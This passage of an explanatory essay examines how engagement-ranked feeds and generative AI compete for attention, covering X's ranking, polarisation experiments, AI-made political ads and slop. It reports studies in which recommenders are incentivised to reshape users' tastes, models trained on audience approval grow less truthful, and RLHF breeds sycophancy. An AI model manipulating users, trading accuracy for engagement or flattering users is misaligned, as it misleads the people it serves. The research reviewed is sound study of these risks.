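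The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The ratings also record immediate reactions, and a momentary dislike of opponents may not become a lasting attitude. The audit is still strong evidence of what the ranking selected, because each participant saw both lists and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results.

### The trouble with replies

A later study suggests that replies are a major source of the problem. In September and October 2024, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their co-authors collected the feeds of 715 American X users, who filled in a questionnaire about 19 personal values such as tolerance and dominance. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values, while the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts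 that clashed with them.

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that offended them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from actions people took more often. Someone who argues with an infuriating post may therefore get more posts like it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the study could not establish why. Bernstein explains in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and platforms treat both kinds of engagement as a sign that people want more.

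The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying caused the later posts. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed much of the explanation. He told users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, posts designed to provoke anger. He said X had since given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data for that figure. In the published code, the change adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, a fourfold increase.

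The change moves friends' posts up relative to strangers' posts, which should push down many provocative posts from strangers but not those from friends. If Dana and the maker of the pool video follow each other, the video's score in the earlier example rises from 0.274 to 1.024.

### Changing the viewer's tastes

So far the system has only learned Dana's tastes, but it can also get better results by changing them. Suppose she finishes 60% of swimming videos and 40% of videos about council scandals, but after watching twenty scandal videos she would finish 90% of them. A system that chooses each video for its immediate result shows her only swimming, and she finishes 60 videos out of 100. A system that maximises completions over all 100 starts with twenty scandal videos, of which she finishes 8, and then shows eighty more, of which she finishes 72. She finishes 80 in total, so training for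 the long-run total favours changing what she likes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that recommender systems can come to change their users even when engineers train each system only on immediate results. The study simulated a feed and added an outer loop that compared several learning systems over time and kept the more successful ones. This loop could favour systems that changed their simulated users in ways that improved the systems' results. Regularly moving the systems between groups of users reduced the effect, because no system then benefited for long from the changes it had caused.

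In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022) trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict, before a company launches a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences. In their simulations, systems trained for long-run engagement pushed preferences towards content that made users easier to satisfy. When the researchers penalised systems for moving preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone, this manipulation decreased and the systems still generated engagement.

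Both papers demonstrate an incentive to change users' tastes, but in simulations where the researchers had made the users changeable. Neither shows that a real platform has changed anyone's tastes this way. X's published formula doesn't reward such changes, since it scores each post on the reactions to that post. However, companies often compare versions of a feed over weeks and keep the one that people use more, which resembles Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. A change in tastes would also be hard to spot in the logs. If Dana starts finishing more scandal videos, the system may have created a new taste or found an existing one. Distinguishing the two would require an experiment that withheld those recommendations from a random group of users.

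### Changing what creators make

Creators on real platforms also respond to ranking. Two days after X released its weights, the marketing agency Foreground Digital advised readers to write posts that people would forward, space them out, and avoid clips shorter than ten seconds. This advice is harmless and may even lead to more useful posts, but under a formula that mainly rewards replies, the equivalent advice would be to start arguments.

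In 2018 Facebook began to give heavy weight to comments and other interactions between users. The former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen called Twitter's 2023 formula "very similar", in a post that CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reproduces. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about how political parties had reacted to the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is a single party's account of itself, but the team was well placed to see which posts worked.

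*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) found a similar pattern among ordinary users. Across 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. Likes and retweets depend on readers as well as on the ranking algorithm, so the tweets alone can't show how much of the change came from the algorithm.

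Creators' adaptation also makes the ranking's full effect harder to measure. Once creators have learned to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, so a comparison like the one by Milli and colleagues can understate what the ranking has done over the years. Experiments that switch a few thousand people to a different feed have the same problem, because creators are still writing for everyone else's ranking.

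## Do engagement-ranked feeds change what people believe?

Ranking by engagement changes what people see, but someone can read angry posts every day without changing their mind. The most direct test is to randomly assign users different feeds and compare their views weeks later. Researchers who did this found that removing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram changed none of the political attitudes they measured, while turning it on for X users changed several.

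### Taking the ranking away

Academics and Meta staff ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a random group of consenting users received a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change detectably.

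A second experiment addressed the fear that people hear only from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4% of their Facebook content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they pushed like-minded content down the feed, which cut its share from about 54% to 36%. None of eight attitude measures moved, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Perhaps there was little to change, since political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. A third experiment removed reshared posts and also left attitudes where they were, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media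 polarizes us overblown?*

Meta's involvement is a worry, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, registered their plans before they had the data, and had Meta's agreement not to block any results.

Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). That is fair for three months of one person's feed, but the findings are weak evidence about slow change. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the four decades to 2020, or less than 0.03 a year. Even if feeds had caused all of it, the rise over three months would be about 0.007, and the Facebook experiments could not detect effects much smaller than 0.03.

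The history of polarisation is another reason to doubt that feeds are its main cause. Polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and other rich countries show no consistent trend. Boxell and co-authors also found that between 1996 and 2012 American polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

### Turning the ranking on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They could run the experiment without X's cooperation because X lets users choose between the two feeds. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

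About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so this was effectively two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked one. Of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one. The rest stayed on the feed they started with. The table shows the effect of each switch compared with staying. The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

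| Outcome | Ranking turned on (points) | 95% interval | Ranking turned off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
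| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, turning the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, which could easily be chance.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two sides. On affective polarisation, then, the X and Meta experiments agree. The extra hostility that Milli and colleagues recorded straight after people read ranked tweets apparently did not build up over seven weeks into a colder view of opponents. (Feelings can move when researchers target hostile posts directly: *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a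 shift of two points on a 100-point scale in ten days.)

Differences between the two feeds may explain why opinions moved to the right. The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% compared with 14.6%), but the mix of sources differed more. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift in opinion was a by-product of ranking for attention, because the most engaging political content at that time and place happened to be conservative. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that X's ranking favoured conservative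 posts for some other reason.

### Why switching off may not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after ranking is turned off. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher among those who had switched ranking on than among those who had left it off. This implies shares of roughly 24% and 15%.

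Suppose Dana has used the ranked feed for years and already follows the accounts it introduced. Her chronological feed is at 24% too. If an experimenter turns her ranking off, she will still see those accounts, so her views probably wouldn't change much. Comparing her with someone still on the ranked feed would show no difference, even if the ranking had once changed both their views.

This could reconcile the two bodies of evidence, because the Meta experiments only switched ranking off, and most of the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. It would also explain why quitting a platform sometimes has political effects when changing the feed has none, since people who quit also lose the accounts they followed. But nobody has run the matching experiment on Facebook, where people mostly connect with friends, family and groups they know from elsewhere. A ranked feed may influence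 those connections much less than it influences which strangers people follow on X.

The explanation also has a gap on X. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. But the experiment did not switch anyone to the ranked feed and then back again. Persistence is inferred by comparing the people whose views changed, who were still on the ranked feed at the final survey, with a different group who had used the ranked feed for longer before switching it off.

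Some support comes from a study that changed which accounts people followed. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports that paying X users to unfollow such influencers improved their feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and that the effect lasted at least six months. But the participants knew which accounts they had unfollowed and could probably guess why they had been asked to, which may have influenced their answers.

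Recommendations don't always lead people towards partisan accounts, either. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions during the 2022 midterm elections. Networks built from those suggestions were less politically uniform, and less likely to share misleading claims about the election, than networks built from other users' endorsements. The audit covered Twitter's explicit suggestions, whereas Gauthier and colleagues studied the accounts people chose to follow after seeing their posts in the feed.

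### How much weight the X result can bear

The positive findings come from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the findings about following come from fewer than half of them. Several intervals in the table begin just above zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates. The evidence for a difference between the two switches looks stronger. If turning the ranking off fully reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined index should have fallen by 0.12, but it rose by 0.02. The gap is 0.14, give or take 0.10, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

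The chronological users were also unusual, because the ranked feed is X's default and they had deliberately left it. They were slightly older than the other users, and more likely to have degrees and to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that may affect how people respond to a ranked feed.

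Imperfect compliance is less of a problem. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who let a browser extension check were on the assigned setting. Noncompliance makes the two groups more alike, so it would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

The experiment covers one platform, one country and one summer. Most of the change in opinion came from Republicans and independents. Democrats barely changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. X has since rewritten much of its ranking, so the effect may now differ in size or direction. The experiment is good evidence that a ranked feed can shift opinions on current issues within weeks, but only moderate evidence that the accounts people follow explain why switching the ranking off doesn't shift those opinions back.

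### Few people see much false content

Even so, feeds may not mislead many people. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that most people see little false or extremist material and that a small minority sees most of it. Around the 2016 American election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. That works out at about 400 times as many exposures per person as among other users. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for almost 80% of exposure to extremist channels.

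A large total audience can hide how small a share of people's feeds the posts made up. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a figure newspapers repeated widely. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds.

Budak and colleagues also argue that the heaviest consumers mostly seek out this material. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers subscribed to those channels or arrived through links from other sites. In another study, bots trained on real people's viewing histories followed YouTube's recommendations and ended up watching less partisan videos than the people did. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not fall, because users found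 it on similar sites.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that ranked feeds show the average American a lot of false content. But most of these studies label whole websites or channels as untrustworthy, so they miss misleading stories from other sources. They wouldn't count the video blaming a developer for the closed swimming pool, or an accurate but one-sided clip. The studies also come mainly from the United States and Western Europe, and Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere. They also think a small, heavily exposed group can still cause harm, so they want platforms to measure exposure among the most exposed users.

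Other researchers think the problem is larger. An article in Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" and cites a commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Neither side's figures settle what the X result means, because the outcomes that changed there were priorities and judgements. Accurate posts can change priorities too, for example when a stream of posts about crime makes a reader care more about crime.

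### Popular views without gatekeepers

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broader sceptical argument in Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (2025). Editors and broadcasters used to decide which views reached a mass audience. They kept out much bigotry and conspiracy theory, but also marginalised conservative views on immigration and crime that many voters held. Williams cites research by Laurenz Guenther, which found that on such cultural issues, the average voter across Europe is as far from the average member of parliament as the average conservative member is from the average socialist one.

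Social media let people publish and find popular opinions without an editor's permission. Williams argues that educated professionals then met opinions they had rarely seen and assumed that the platforms had created them. He cites research in which Joe Uscinski and others found that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common now than in the past. He also argues that bad content gets engagement because it matches what many people already believe, and that a public with better judgement would get better feeds from the same algorithms.

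Williams concedes that platforms reward low-quality discourse and that their algorithms make popular content worse, but he objects to giving them most of the blame. He does not find his own account reassuring, because he fears that publicising popular ideas has normalised some dangerous ones and strengthened authoritarian movements.

The argument explains well why an audience for such content exists, and it usefully corrects accounts in which a feed turns contented moderates into fanatics. It explains the X experiment less well. X's chronological feed has no newspaper editors either, and participants in both groups could follow whomever they liked, so the absence of gatekeepers can't explain why their opinions diverged after only one group switched to the ranked feed.

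A feed can change people's opinions by giving them what they want. Williams could reply that the ranking merely helped conservative-leaning users find accounts they would enjoy, and the weak response among Democrats fits that explanation. But because users were randomly assigned, those who stayed on the chronological feed should have had similar tastes, and their opinions changed less.

### Separating influence from demand

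A third group could help show how much the ranking adds to existing demand. This group would get a chronological feed and a plain, searchable directory of the accounts that the ranked feed promotes. If they follow the same accounts and their views change as much as the ranked group's, access to those accounts was enough to produce the change. If their views don't change but the ranked group's do, the ranking caused the change.

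Another approach is to assign people content they did not choose. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged random groups to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. The strongest encouragement was nine quizzes, each worth $20, about the creators' non-political videos. People given this incentive to follow progressive creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than those given it to follow non-political creators. They also gave more to liberal causes but were no more likely to vote.

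Around the election, that is close to the size of the shift on X, but in the opposite political direction. The effects appeared larger among viewers whose existing views the content challenged, which suggests that creators did more than reinforce what people already believed. Part of the gap arose because people assigned non-political creators became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this most likely happened because these participants spent more time on social media while right-leaning content was dominant there. The experiment shows that months of exposure can change opinions, but not how often an engagement-ranked feed has the same effect, because the researchers picked the creators and paid people to pay attention.

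Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, that opinion changes last because people keep following accounts they began following while ranking was on, needs to be tested by turning ranking on and then off for the same people. After seven weeks of ranking, a random half of those returning to the chronological feed would also lose every account they had followed since the start. If the explanation is right, opinions should drift back mainly in that half. If they drift back in both halves, the effect depends on continued ranking, and if they drift back in neither, it no longer depends on the accounts.

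Capture also depends on whether false posts change people's opinions as much as true ones do, so even a clear change in opinion would not be enough to establish it. The main outcomes in the X experiment were opinions, so they can't show whether the ranked feed left people better or worse informed.

None of these designs would capture the normalising effect that worries Williams. If an idea spreads because everyone can see how popular it is, changing the feeds of a few thousand people won't reveal that effect, since they still live among everyone else. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to avoid this problem with a simulation fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, attention spread across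 more sources, audiences became less segregated, and engagement fell modestly. But the model contains retweets rather than beliefs, and it assumes that nobody retweets an account they did not retweet the month before, so it leaves out newly discovered accounts, which are central to the explanation that Gauthier and colleagues propose.

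## What happens when AI generates content to win attention?

A recommender system can only rank what people have already posted. If nobody in town has made a gripping video about the closed swimming pool, the system can't put one at the top of Dana's feed. A generative model removes that limit because it can produce the missing post, or a thousand versions of it. A second model can then predict which version will get the most engagement, so finding an unusually gripping one takes very little effort.

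### The best of a million drafts

Suppose a model writes many random drafts of the pool story. The drafts vary in accuracy and in grip, meaning how strongly they hold readers, and both follow a bell curve. The producer publishes only the most gripping draft. With 10 drafts, the published draft's grip is about 1.5 standard deviations above average. With 1,000 drafts it is about 3.2 above, and with a million, about 4.9.

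The producer never looked at accuracy, but the choice can change it anyway. If grip and accuracy are correlated, then, with both measured in standard deviations from the average:

expected accuracy of the winner = correlation × grip of the winner

Someone reading the drafts one by one would probably never notice a correlation as weak as −0.1. The table shows how it affects the winning draft.

| Drafts | Winner's grip | Expected accuracy, correlation −0.1 | Expected accuracy, correlation +0.1 |
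|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | −0.49 | +0.49 |

With the negative correlation, the winner of a million drafts is less accurate than the average draft about 69% of the time, compared with 56% for the winner of ten. With the positive correlation, generating more drafts improves accuracy by the same amount. The harm therefore depends on how grip relates to truth, which probably varies by topic and audience. A writer who is free to invent has more dramatic material than one who sticks to the inspector's report, which lowers the correlation. But swimmers who walk past the pool every day may lose interest in a post that gets the facts wrong, which raises it.

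Having many drafts to choose from also lets a producer make the winning draft much more accurate while losing little grip. Suppose the correlation between grip and accuracy is −0.1 and the producer first discards the less accurate half of the million drafts. The winner's grip drops only from 4.9 to about 4.6, while its expected accuracy rises from −0.49 to about +0.65. But somebody has to check the drafts, and a producer paid by the click isn't paid for that work.

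The example exaggerates what a real producer could achieve. A producer can only predict grip before publishing, and if those predictions correlate with actual grip at only 0.5, the draft chosen from a million has an actual grip of 2.4. Drafts from one model also tend to be similar, which leaves less variation to choose from. And the relationship may change at the extremes, where inventing something may be the only way left to add drama.

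### Training a model on clicks

A company can train the model so that its typical draft is more like the one it would otherwise have picked from a million. Researchers were already doing this for advertising by 2023, when *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* surveyed many studies that trained ad-writing systems on measures such as click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

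The best test on real people comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called AdLlama. The researchers paired human-written ad texts that Facebook advertisers had run with the same image and target audience, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair would have the higher click-through rate. They then trained a small language model to write new ad texts that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for writing long texts and for drifting too far from its starting point.

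For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. Advertisers wrote the original text and decided which suggestions to run. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 1% to 13% for the increase, so it is fairly clear that AdLlama raised the click-through rate, but not by how much. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked its writing.

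This was a single round of training on past ads. Jiang and colleagues point out that a company could also train the model on the results of its own ads, which might lead to formats that no advertiser has tried. The experiment shows that training on audience response works, at least modestly, but its main results cover only clicks and the number of ads, so how the training affects accuracy remains unknown.

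### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025) measured truthfulness in *Moloch's Bargain*, though mostly with simulated audiences. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions from each source. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different life stories, commented on both and chose one.

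El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that won. A second method, which usually produced more popular text, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check messages from before and after training against their sources and flag problems. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged for the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
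|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation (the first entry for Qwen), amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. Some of the errors were small. One post changed the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from the article's "at least 78" to 80.

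Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular. In the selection example's terms, grip and accuracy seem to have been negatively related in Qwen's posts and positively related in Llama's. The result also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, education and income instead of life stories, populist rhetoric rose again by an average of 19%, and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

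The simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the source, so it had little chance to penalise a message for an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge. That knowledge can help people check claims about a local swimming pool, but it is much less help with claims about a bombing in another country.

In the one task tested on real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. So the gain in appeal carried over to humans for sales pitches, but the study didn't test whether humans also reward the disinformation. The study is good evidence that competing for an audience can make a model less truthful without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real feed, or of how models far more capable than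 these two would behave.

When El and Zou tried the same training on one of OpenAI's models, the company's system rejected the election task. They found no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media engagement.

### Political advertising in 2026

Campaigns could use AI without training their own models. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes its total from the journalism institute Poynter. That total is more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 election. The money paid for showing the ads to voters, and the ads themselves may have cost very little to make.

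In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made ads with about $20 million in spending. By early September there were 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 220 videos and $137 million by 11 October. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of those videos and 88% of the spending.

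But disclosure became less common. In May, 48% of the ads carried a notice that they used AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By October, fewer than 30% did.

These totals cover different uses of AI. Some ads only used AI images in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others showed opponents saying things they never said. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes another ad, viewed millions of times, in which a fake Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children. The Wesleyan researchers are sure that their totals are too low, because many uses of AI leave no visible trace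 and no federal rule requires a label.

The spending shows that campaigns find generated video useful, but not whether the ads changed votes or how many campaigns made lots of versions and kept the most gripping ones. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that an ad may influence voters even when they recognise it as AI-generated. He also worries that some people will decide they can't believe anything, which would make it hard for them to vote based on facts.

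### Cheap content and the payments behind it

Most AI-generated content has no political purpose. People call it slop when someone produces it in bulk with little effort. Carrigan, in *You can't understand 'AI slop' without understanding engagement farming*, argues that slop grew out of an older habit of seeking the most engagement for the least work. People learned this habit because platforms have long rewarded popular accounts with money and status, and language models have since cut the work to almost nothing.

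Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. A video that costs $100 to make needs 100,000 views to break even, so its maker has to expect it to do well. A generated clip that costs ten cents needs only 100. For the same $100, someone can post a thousand clips and double their money if one of them reaches 200,000 views, even if nobody watches the rest. They don't have to know what people like, because the platform's ranking picks out the popular clip at no charge and the view counts show which one to copy. This works like the earlier selection example, except that the audience judges the drafts.

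According to figures collected in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), AI had generated half of all the photos on Adobe Stock by April 2025, more than 300 million, and 28% of the new music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer that September. These figures overstate AI content's share of people's attention, since many uploads find no audience, but some attract large ones. One YouTube channel of AI videos had 600,000 subscribers in 2025, and individual videos had reached 20 million views.

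AI is also used to generate local news. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) cites a report in *The Guardian* that News Corp Australia was publishing 3,000 AI-generated "local" stories a week. In November 2026, the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn published a report (also listed by Deck) asking whether bots were running several local news sites in the area. On one of them, at least three journalists had author pages with stories they hadn't written and photographs of other people. *Slopaganda* notes that readers tend to trust local news more than the national press. This may make local news especially attractive to imitate.

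### Feeds made entirely by AI

Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app rose quickly and then fell, which suggests that AI-generated content is not irresistible. Launched in September 2025, Sora worked like TikTok but showed only AI-generated videos, including realistic ones of its users. It had 100,000 downloads on its first day despite being invitation-only, and passed a million faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, iAfrica reports. By January 2026, Sora had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States.

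In March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It set 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for developers' access, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points out that Sora used a great deal of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, so boredom may not have been the main reason for the closure. Cost also limits the search for gripping content, because a producer can afford to discard a million drafts of a paragraph but hardly a million videos.

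Meta runs a similar feed called Vibes. It began inside the Meta AI app, and in February 2026 Meta was testing it as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, citing "strong early traction" (Social Media Today, *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed*). There appear to be no later reports that it has closed. But the test is weak evidence of demand, because Meta tries out a lot of apps. *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers the latest, a guide to local events.

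Sora's decline suggests that novelty attracted people but didn't keep them, though downloads and chart positions don't measure how long people watched. The decline is weak evidence about generated clips in ordinary feeds, where each clip competes with human-made videos and the ranking shows only the ones that do well, so viewers see a much better selection than Sora could offer from AI alone.

### Does AI output drift towards the instantly likeable?

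Klinge and colleagues argue that language models produce kitsch even when nobody is trying to attract clicks. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's definition, in which kitsch appeals to stock emotions such as love or nostalgia, presents its subject competently and conventionally, and adds nothing new to how people see it. Two stages of training push models towards kitsch. Learning to predict the next word favours whatever is common in existing writing. Further training on human ratings, which chatbot makers use to make answers more pleasing, then favours whatever most people like immediately.

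To test this, they took ten successful stories from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o reduced each story to its premise, then wrote a new one from that premise without access to the original. In the main study, 101 people read pairs of stories without being told who wrote them. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons and found it kitschier in 59.5%. The kitsch result depended heavily on how readers defined the word. Those who defined it as emotionally charged content found the AI story kitschier 85% of the time, compared with 32% for those who defined it as bad art.

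The AI stories all came from GPT-4o, now an old model, and readers spent a few minutes with each. Enjoying a sentimental story also isn't capture, since many of the readers might happily endorse their choice. Still, readers enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more than those by prizewinning amateurs, even though it wrote only one draft per premise, so a producer who selects for appeal would be choosing among stories that people already enjoy.

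Kitsch is also a poor match for a supernormal stimulus. The red rod shown to gull chicks went beyond anything in nature, while kitsch stays close to the familiar. Next-word prediction favours typical output, and it takes selection or training on a score to push that output towards the extreme. One fear is that kitsch and supernormal stimuli will combine over time. Generated faces would become more symmetrical and animals cuter, audiences would get used to them, real performers and politicians would copy the look, and the next models would learn from the result. This is possible, but each step could stall, and it is hard to show that AI caused any particular trend.

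A sceptic can reply that AI only speeds up an old process. Editors, songwriters and propagandists have always tried things out, watched the reaction and dropped the failures, and the internet let millions more people do the same. The selection example partly supports the sceptic, because producing more drafts has sharply diminishing returns. Going from ten drafts to a thousand adds 1.7 standard deviations of grip, while going from a thousand to a million adds only 1.6.

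Klincewicz and colleagues think that AI propaganda does differ in kind, mainly because it can be aimed at small groups or single readers. The same bell curves suggest that this targeting could matter more than volume. Suppose half the variation in a draft's grip is common to all readers and half is personal. A producer who writes 1,000 drafts and sends everyone the one with the highest average grip achieves a grip of about 2.3 on each reader. Sending each reader the draft that grips them most raises that to 3.2. The producer would have to write about 250,000 drafts to find one that matched this when sent to everyone.

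Recommender systems already personalise what people see, but they can only choose from existing posts, and no human would write a thousand versions of the pool story for one small town. But the calculation assumes that the producer can predict each reader's response perfectly. Past claims about targeting went beyond the evidence, and Klincewicz and colleagues themselves think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that aimed political ads at American voters in 2016, was unjustified.

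Some human creators follow their own tastes and ignore what is popular, which keeps odd and unfashionable work in circulation. If a few similar models produce most of the content, that variety could shrink. Audiences counteract this to some extent because they tire of a style once it is everywhere, as they already have with some styles they associate with AI.

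## Can a chatbot trained to please capture its user?

Dana tells a chatbot what she thinks, whereas a feed has to infer it from what she watches. Suppose she asks whether the council closed the swimming pool to sell the land, and adds that she is fairly sure it did. The easiest way to please her is to agree. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training can produce it even if nobody at the company wants it.

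### How a slight preference grows

Companies commonly turn a language model into an assistant in much the same way Meta trained its ad-writing model, but the reward model learns from human raters' choices instead of clicks. The raters pick the better of two answers, and the company trains the language model to write answers the raters would probably pick. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

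*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. Light training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if, among the answers it already tends to write, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user.

A simplified version of their model shows how far a small bias can go. Suppose raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correction choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, and that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, as do all corrections. Then:

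odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (55/45)^β

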